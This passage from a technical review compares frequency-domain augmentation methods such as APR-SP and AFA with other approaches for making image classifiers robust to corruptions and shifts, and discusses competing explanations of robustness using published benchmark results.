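$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{APR}\big(\mathrm{Low}(x_i),\, x_z\big) + \mathrm{High}(x_j)$$

In this formula, APR keeps the phase of its first argument and uses the amplitude of its second. The network should therefore learn to rely on low frequencies and phase. Applying the steps in reverse order, with the amplitude swap first, worked poorly.

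The blur is milder than the description suggests. In tests with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, a filter three pixels wide gave the best balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. Its weights are about (0.11, 0.79, 0.11), so the "low-frequency" part keeps 57% of the strength of the fastest horizontal wave. The method therefore weakens the link between fine detail and the label without removing it, as Yucel and colleagues intended.

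In their abstract, they claim results competitive with or better than the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. They also claim a wider range of benefits than is usual for frequency methods, including greater robustness to adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10, though for that test they combined their augmentation with adversarial training.

### Comparison under the same training

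Vaish and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with several augmentations, each with and without AFA. PRIME draws its transformations from distributions designed to be as varied as possible, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation at a random strength. Each cell lists clean accuracy on ImageNet, followed by mCE on ImageNet-C.

| Augmentation | Without AFA | With AFA |
|---|---|---|
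| Standard crops and flips | 75.6% / 76.7% | 76.5% / 68.0% |
| APR-SP | 71.9% / 72.7% | 74.4% / 66.7% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 74.7% / 72.0% | 75.6% / 62.9% |
| TrivialAugment | 75.9% / 71.7% | 76.6% / 63.1% |
| PRIME | 72.1% / 64.9% | 74.5% / 59.2% |

AFA clearly outperformed APR-SP in this comparison, on both clean and corrupted images. But APR-SP did much worse here than in its original tests, where it had a clean accuracy of 75.6% and lowered the mCE by 15.6 points, from a baseline of 80.6% to 65.0%. Here it lowered the mCE by only 4.0 points. AFA lowered it by 8.7 points, which is still less than APR-SP's original reduction.

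Different versions of the ImageNet-C files could explain part of this gap, but not the drop of nearly four points in clean accuracy. The training must have differed too, so the table does not show which approach is better.

AugMix also scored worse than in the earlier comparison, probably in part because Vaish and colleagues trained for only 90 passes through the data. In their breakdown by corruption type, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix alone for 180 passes did better in most cases than one trained with both AugMix and AFA. They attribute this to the longer training, which apparently outweighed the benefit of AFA's added waves.

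PRIME, which Vaish and colleagues classify as a purely visual augmentation, had a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than either frequency method used alone. But it lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points, while AFA raised it by 0.9. PRIME needs about half as much computation as AFA but more memory.

### Do the gains add up?

The ImageNet results can be used to check whether two gains are independent. If they are, the combined reduction in mCE should roughly equal the sum of the separate reductions.

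| Combination with AFA | Sum of separate reductions | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 13.4 points | 13.8 points |
| TrivialAugment | 13.7 points | 13.6 points |
| PRIME | 20.5 points | 17.5 points |
| APR-SP | 12.7 points | 10.0 points |

Combining AFA with either of the first two visual augmentations gives nearly the sum of their separate gains. This supports the claim by Vaish and colleagues that single waves cover variations that visual transformations leave out. AFA's gains overlap more with those of PRIME and APR-SP, which itself changes the spectrum. However, AFA adds a second copy of every image to the training, so some of its benefit in each combination may come from the extra computation.

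Chen, Peng and colleagues found that the gains overlapped more when they combined APR-SP with DeepAugment, which distorts images by disturbing an image-processing network. APR-SP alone lowered the mCE by 15.6 points, DeepAugment alone by 17.5, and the two together by 23.1, to 57.5%. The combination's clean accuracy was 73.6%, about 2.5 points below that of the standard network.

On CIFAR-10-C there is less room for improvement. A ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 73.7% with standard training, 88.2% with AFA, 89.8% with PRIME and 90.6% with both. AFA added 14.5 points to standard training but only 0.8 to PRIME. For a CCT trained with PRIME on CIFAR-100, adding AFA made practically no difference to accuracy on corrupted images.

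### Recent results without frequency augmentation

Some of the best recent scores come from methods that do not use the Fourier transform. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reported 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. They added generated images to the original training set and redrew many of the real and generated images in the style of paintings. They also used TrivialAugment, patches of noise and Random Erasing, which covers parts of an image.

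Like an amplitude swap, the style transfer keeps an object's shape but replaces its texture. But it changes the feature maps of a trained network instead of Fourier amplitudes, giving each map the mean and standard deviation it has for a painting. Siedel and colleagues suggest that the method is particularly useful for generated pictures because it hides their unrealistic textures.

The table lists this result alongside those of the frequency methods. Scores are directly comparable only within the same network, because architecture and training time differ between the groups.

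| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.2% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | AFA | 94.7% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-18 | PRIME and AFA | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | Standard | 94.8% | 73.1% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | AugMix | 95.1% | 88.8% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | APR-SP | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | Standard | 94.6% | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise | 96.8% | 91.7% |
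| WideResNet-28-4 | NoisyMix, 600 passes | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | Stylised synthetic images, 600 passes | 97.0% | 93.5% |

NoisyMix, the previous leader, combines AugMix with noise and blends of different images. The stylised images improved on it by only 0.7 points, and Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs in their comparisons. The lead was larger on harder datasets, at 74.9% against 72.8% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.2% against 41.3% on TinyImageNet-C. TrivialAugment includes transformations that overlap with some of the test corruptions, which probably raises these scores.

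Style transfer also slows training. One pass through CIFAR-100 took 2.7 times as long with style transfer as with standard training, and 2.1 times as long with NoisyMix. On TinyImageNet, style transfer and NoisyMix took about equally long.

Siedel and colleagues found that combining more methods did not always improve accuracy on corrupted images. Random Erasing and noise raised accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it slightly on TinyImageNet-C. Adding Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered accuracy on corrupted images for all three datasets, by up to 2.7 points.

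For ImageNet, *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network's filters instead of the training images. Early in training, the method keeps the half of the first-layer filters whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of those it kept. Training then continues as usual. The method adds almost no computation.

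This lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Vaish and colleagues' baseline had the same mCE and almost the same accuracy, and AFA reduced mCE by twice as much without lowering clean accuracy. However, AFA doubles the computation, and no single experiment has compared the two methods.

Yang and colleagues also tested a modern training recipe that uses TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing and runs for 600 passes instead of 90. Without any frequency augmentation, it raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 80.7% and lowered its mCE to 66.5%, slightly better than AFA's 68.0% after 90 passes. Adding their filter method lowered the mCE further, to 61.5%, but reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points. On the larger ConvNeXt-Base, adding the filter method to the recipe lowered the mCE from 53.6% to 50.7%.

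Earlier training on a larger dataset can matter as much as augmentation. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet, on TinyImageNet. With only basic augmentation, it classified 54.6% of the corrupted images in TinyImageNet-C correctly, more than their best smaller network trained from scratch. Their full method raised this to 62.0%. However, the transformer had already learned from closely related photographs and categories in ImageNet.

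## How much of robustness do frequencies explain?

Ordinary image transformations and larger training sets can make networks as robust as frequency augmentation does, so frequencies may be only one of several causes of robustness. Much of the evidence for the Fourier view also comes from comparing a few networks at a time, though two studies have tested this view on dozens. Other researchers explain the benefits of augmentation without referring to frequencies.

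### Frequency measures across many networks

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, all on ImageNet without outside data. For each network, they divided its accuracy on low-pass filtered photographs by its accuracy on unfiltered ones. Their low-frequency bias is the average of this ratio over four filter widths, the narrowest keeping about 1% of an image's frequency components and the widest about 15%. The high-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass filtered photographs.

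They then checked whether networks with a higher ratio also did better on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult ones, drawings and other renditions, and adversarial perturbations. Across all 48 networks, a stronger low-frequency bias was associated with greater robustness to adversarial perturbations but had no meaningful correlation with performance on the other three groups.

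The table shows why the correlation with corrupted images no longer holds. SwAV first trains the network on unlabelled images. The adversarial perturbations in the last column change each pixel by at most 0.2% of the brightness range.

| Training | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.01 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% |
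| SwAV | 0.43 | 0.01 | 75.3% | 41.5% | 14.8% |
| NoisyMix | 0.75 | 0.01 | 77.1% | 54.2% | 50.7% |
| PRIME | 0.71 | 0.13 | 76.9% | 55.3% | 30.8% |
| DeepAugment | 0.77 | 0.06 | 76.7% | 54.4% | 32.5% |
| Adversarial, weaker | 0.74 | 0.00 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, stronger | 0.78 | 0.00 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 52.6% |

DeepAugment and the stronger adversarial training produce almost the same low-frequency bias, but accuracy on ImageNet-C is 54% with DeepAugment and 29% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean photographs explains only part of this gap, because it keeps 53% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, while the DeepAugment network keeps 71%.

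Among networks without adversarial training, those with a stronger low-frequency bias tended to do moderately better on corrupted images, but among adversarially trained networks they tended to do worse.

High-frequency bias had moderate to strong positive correlations with every group of tests except adversarial perturbations. This is surprising, because most common corruptions damage high frequencies, and a network that uses them should suffer more. But the measure barely separates most networks. Even the network with the strongest bias recognised only about 9% of the high-pass filtered images, and most others recognised almost none. Thirteen adversarially trained networks scored 0.00, and some of these are the least accurate networks, which may account for part of the correlation. The standard and NoisyMix networks both scored 0.01 but differed by 13 points on ImageNet-C.

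Gavrikov and Keuper also measured each network's channel, the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. They used far more images than Subramanian and colleagues and adjusted for networks that do badly at low contrast. Networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on ordinary and corrupted photographs, though with many exceptions. The channel's centre frequency did not correlate with performance on any group of tests. They conclude that no single bias explains how well a network performs on new kinds of images.

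### Sensitivity to amplitude

Across many networks, accuracy on altered or newly collected test images rises roughly in line with accuracy on the original test set. A few networks do better on these images than the trend predicts, which researchers call effective robustness. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for a property that these networks share.

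One of its measures tests how a network responds when an image gradually takes on the amplitudes of another. If *a*₀ and *p*₀ are the amplitudes and phases of the first image and *a*₁ the amplitudes of the second, the images along the path are

$$x_\lambda = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[(1-\lambda)\,a_0 + \lambda\,a_1\big]\,e^{\,i p_0}\Big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Each path has 100 steps. The consistent distance is the position along the path of the first image that the network labels differently. The high frequency fraction measures how abruptly the network's predictions change along the path, not fine detail in the image. It is low if the probability of "dog" declines smoothly from 0.9 to 0.6, and high if the probability jumps up and down on the way.

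For ImageNet, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested 28 standard networks, five from a leaderboard for corrupted images, and 33 versions of CLIP. The amplitude measures predicted the CLIP versions' accuracy on altered images very well, often with an *R*² of 0.9 or more, which means that a straight line accounts for at least 90% of the variation between versions. The CLIP versions' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted it much less well.

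The 33 versions are blends of only three pairs of networks, so they provide weaker evidence than 33 independently trained networks would. Each pair consists of a pretrained CLIP model and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, and each blend averages their weights in a different proportion. Many properties of a network probably change smoothly with that proportion, so sensitivity to amplitude could correlate with robustness without causing it. The result supports the idea that robust networks depend less on amplitude, but it does not show whether they rely more on low or high frequencies, because the ImageNet paths changed the amplitudes at all frequencies together.

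The amplitude and phase measures did worse on CIFAR-10. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained three architectures on it with no extra augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise, and removed between 50% and 95% of the weights by several methods. The measures sometimes predicted accuracy on altered images, but they failed to explain most of the differences in accuracy on high-frequency corruptions such as noise. Accuracy on clean images also predicted little about accuracy on these corruptions. With one family of weight-removal methods, networks with higher clean accuracy did worse on them, the reverse of the usual trend.

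One finding does support the frequency account. Networks were more accurate on corruptions whose spectrum resembled that of their training images. For example, training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on noise, and AugMix improved it on contrast and blur. But images with similar spectra often look similar in other ways too, so frequency may not be what explains the result.

### Similarity between training and test images

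Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose that augmentation helps when some of the altered training images resemble the corrupted test images. They measure resemblance with the last hidden layer of a trained network, *φ*. An image transformation *t* moves the features of an image *x* from *φ*(*x*) to *φ*(*t*(*x*)), and the average movement over many images describes the transformation:

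$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(t(x)) - \varphi(x)\big], \qquad d = \min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

The distance *d* is the distance between the average effect of a corruption *c* and the effect of the closest of many randomly drawn augmentations *a*. Suppose there are two features and the corruption moves them by (3,0) on average, while three augmentations move them by (0,4), (3,1) and (−5,0). Their distances from the corruption are 5, 1 and 8, so *d* = 1. The average effect of the three augmentations is about 4 from that of the corruption.

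Mintun and colleagues use the minimum because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error low. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was close to zero.

They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. A smaller distance went with a lower error on most CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15. Brightness was an exception, and for AutoAugment the distance did not predict the error on fog.

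The frequency and similarity accounts make different predictions about blur. Motion blur smears an image along a line, and glass blur shuffles nearby pixels. Both damage fine detail, so the frequency account predicts that training with noise will help on both. But noise added in patches is close to glass blur by Mintun and colleagues' measure, because the shuffled pixels look like noise. Yin and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation helped on glass blur but hurt on motion blur, which fits the similarity account better. That account could also fit the failure of fog noise, which has the spectrum of fog without its loss of contrast.

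Another prediction is that the gains shrink on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. To build ImageNet-C̄, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and chose the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary network about the same. The table gives the error of ResNet-50 networks on both benchmarks. The last two columns show by how many percentage points each method reduced the error of standard training.

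| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C̄, Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths of its gain, while AugMix, which uses more varied transformations, kept more than half. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the drops.

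The similarity measure has weaknesses. It relies on the features of a trained network, so corruptions it rates as similar may not look similar to a person. If those features respond mainly to certain frequencies, the similarity and frequency explanations overlap. The measure also placed one of the new corruptions, which adds scattered dark pixels, far from impulse noise. Yet every augmentation method reduced the error on it, as one would expect if the two were similar.

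### Flat minima

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) explains the gains through the network's weights. Training searches for weights with a low loss. The network has reached a flat minimum if small changes to those weights barely raise the loss.

Yoo and Yoon connect changes in the image to changes in the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* = 2 by its only weight *θ* = 3, which gives 6. Raising the input to 2.2 gives 6.6, and so does raising the weight to 3.3 instead. A network that tolerates small changes to its input therefore also tolerates some changes to its weights. Yoo and Yoon use an approximation for small changes to extend this idea to networks with many weights. They conclude that augmentation leads to flatter minima if it can produce every image within some small distance of the original. From this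 they derive an upper limit on the error for changed test data, and this limit becomes tighter as that distance grows.

If this account is right, an augmentation's benefit depends on how many altered images stay close to the originals, whatever their frequencies. Yoo and Yoon tested five methods. Among them, RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations, PixMix blends images with other pictures such as fractals, and StyleAug changes an image's style. In the table, an altered image counts as close if its distance from the original is within 0.5 on CIFAR-100 or 40 on ImageNet. The other columns show each method's change in error score on corrupted images, in points, so negative numbers are improvements.

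| Augmentation | Close images, CIFAR-100 | Change, CIFAR-100-C | Close images, ImageNet | Change, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 9.9% | −16.4 | 1.1% | −0.03 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | −12.5 | 0.3% | −2.5 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | −23.9 | 0.5% | −7.9 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | +3.3 | 1.1% | −12.7 |
| StyleAug | 0% | +11.9 | 0.01% | +6.2 |

DeepAugment supports the account, since it helped only on ImageNet, where it produced many close images. StyleAug produced almost none on either dataset and made both results worse. Yoo and Yoon also report that more close images bring larger gains, but their figures contradict this. PixMix helped most on CIFAR-100, although only 0.1% of its images were close. On ImageNet, AugMix produced as many close images as DeepAugment but had almost no effect. StyleAug achieved the largest gain of the five methods on PACS, a collection of photographs, drawings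 and paintings.

The theorem also can't explain why training with Gaussian noise lowers accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions. Its condition holds, since every small change to an image has some chance of occurring as random noise. The lower accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits how large the error can be. The frequency account does better here because it predicts which corruptions noise training will help with and which it will make worse, although some of its predictions are wrong.

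### The spectrum of a shift

The same approach can be applied to shifts by asking which frequencies a small movement disturbs. By the shift theorem, a cyclic shift of *d* pixels in a row of *N* multiplies the component *X*[*k*] by a factor of length 1. Subtracting the original component gives

$$\big|X_{\text{shifted}}[k]-X[k]\big| = \big|e^{-2\pi i kd/N}-1\big|\,\big|X[k]\big| = 2\left|\sin\frac{\pi k d}{N}\right|\,\big|X[k]\big|$$

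The last step holds because two points on a circle of radius 1, separated by an angle *α*, are 2 sin(*α*/2) apart. The table gives the size of the change as a multiple of the wave's amplitude.

| Width and shift | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, shift of 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 32 pixels, shift of 1 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.00 | – |
| 32 pixels, shift of 3 | 0.58 | 1.99 | 2.00 | – |

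In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift hardly affects the slowest wave but reverses the fastest, a change of twice its amplitude. For waves with more than about 37 cycles across the image, the change is larger than the wave's amplitude. A one-pixel shift therefore mostly disturbs fine detail. In a CIFAR-10 image, a three-pixel shift also considerably disturbs broad patches.

This calculation is about images, so it only suggests that a network which relies less on fine detail should be steadier under one-pixel shifts. The network's structure matters too. A network with a stride of one everywhere, wrap-around borders and global pooling is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, even if it uses only the highest frequencies. A network that relies mainly on low frequencies can still be unstable if its nonlinear functions create high frequencies before a later layer with a stride above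 one.

A shift also differs from noise because it leaves every amplitude unchanged and changes all the phases in a coordinated way. Training with random noise teaches a network to tolerate unrelated changes at many frequencies, so robustness to one may not bring robustness to the other. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training, which reduces sensitivity to high frequencies, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under the worst shift. However, those shifts went up to three pixels, far enough to disturb low frequencies as well, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unshifted images too.

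### Does robustness to corruptions bring stability under shifts?

ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C by Hendrycks and Dietterich, measures how steady predictions are. It consists of short sequences in which an image changes gradually, and small translations are one of several kinds of change. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\{f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\Big\}$$

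If a network labels five successive frames dog, dog, cat, cat and dog, its label changes at two of the four steps, so its flip probability is 0.5. In noise sequences, each later frame is compared with the first frame instead of the previous one. The mean flip rate is the network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the kinds of change. A lower rate means the network's predictions are steadier.

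Vaish and colleagues measured this rate for ResNet-50 networks with and without AFA, their method of adding single waves to training images.

| Training | Mean flip rate without AFA | With AFA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| APR-SP | 60.2% | 54.9% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 60.9% | 44.5% |
| TrivialAugment | 51.9% | 45.1% |
| PRIME | 45.4% | 40.4% |

Adding AFA made the network steadier in every case. It also lowered the compact convolutional transformer's rate from 48.3% to 38.4%. But these rates are averages over all kinds of change, and Vaish and colleagues give no separate figure for translations. Since AFA works particularly well against noise, much of the improvement could come from the noise sequences.

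The same results show that a network can be more robust to corruptions without being steadier. Compared with standard training, APR-SP and AugMix lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 4.0 and 4.7 points, but both had slightly higher flip rates. The Fourier view may explain this for APR-SP, which trains networks to depend on phase instead of amplitude, because a shift changes only phase. APR-SP's lower accuracy on clean images could also explain its higher flip rate, because a less accurate network is uncertain about more images.

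Conversely, making a network more stable under shifts might make it more robust to corruptions. When a layer uses a stride, aliasing can turn high-frequency noise into what looks like a real change in brightness. Blurring before the stride weakens this noise. Anti-aliasing should therefore help against high-frequency noise but not against fog or low contrast, which mainly change frequencies that the blur lets through.

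The effects of Saikia and colleagues' smoothness penalty followed this pattern, which supports it indirectly. But the penalty discourages fine detail throughout the first layer's feature maps, including detail that the next stride could represent correctly. It also made the networks less accurate on undamaged pictures, whereas Zhang's blur layers made ResNet-50 slightly more accurate on them. Preventing aliasing may therefore harm accuracy less than suppressing fine detail in general. Testing the same architecture with and without blur layers, one corruption at a time, separates the two effects.
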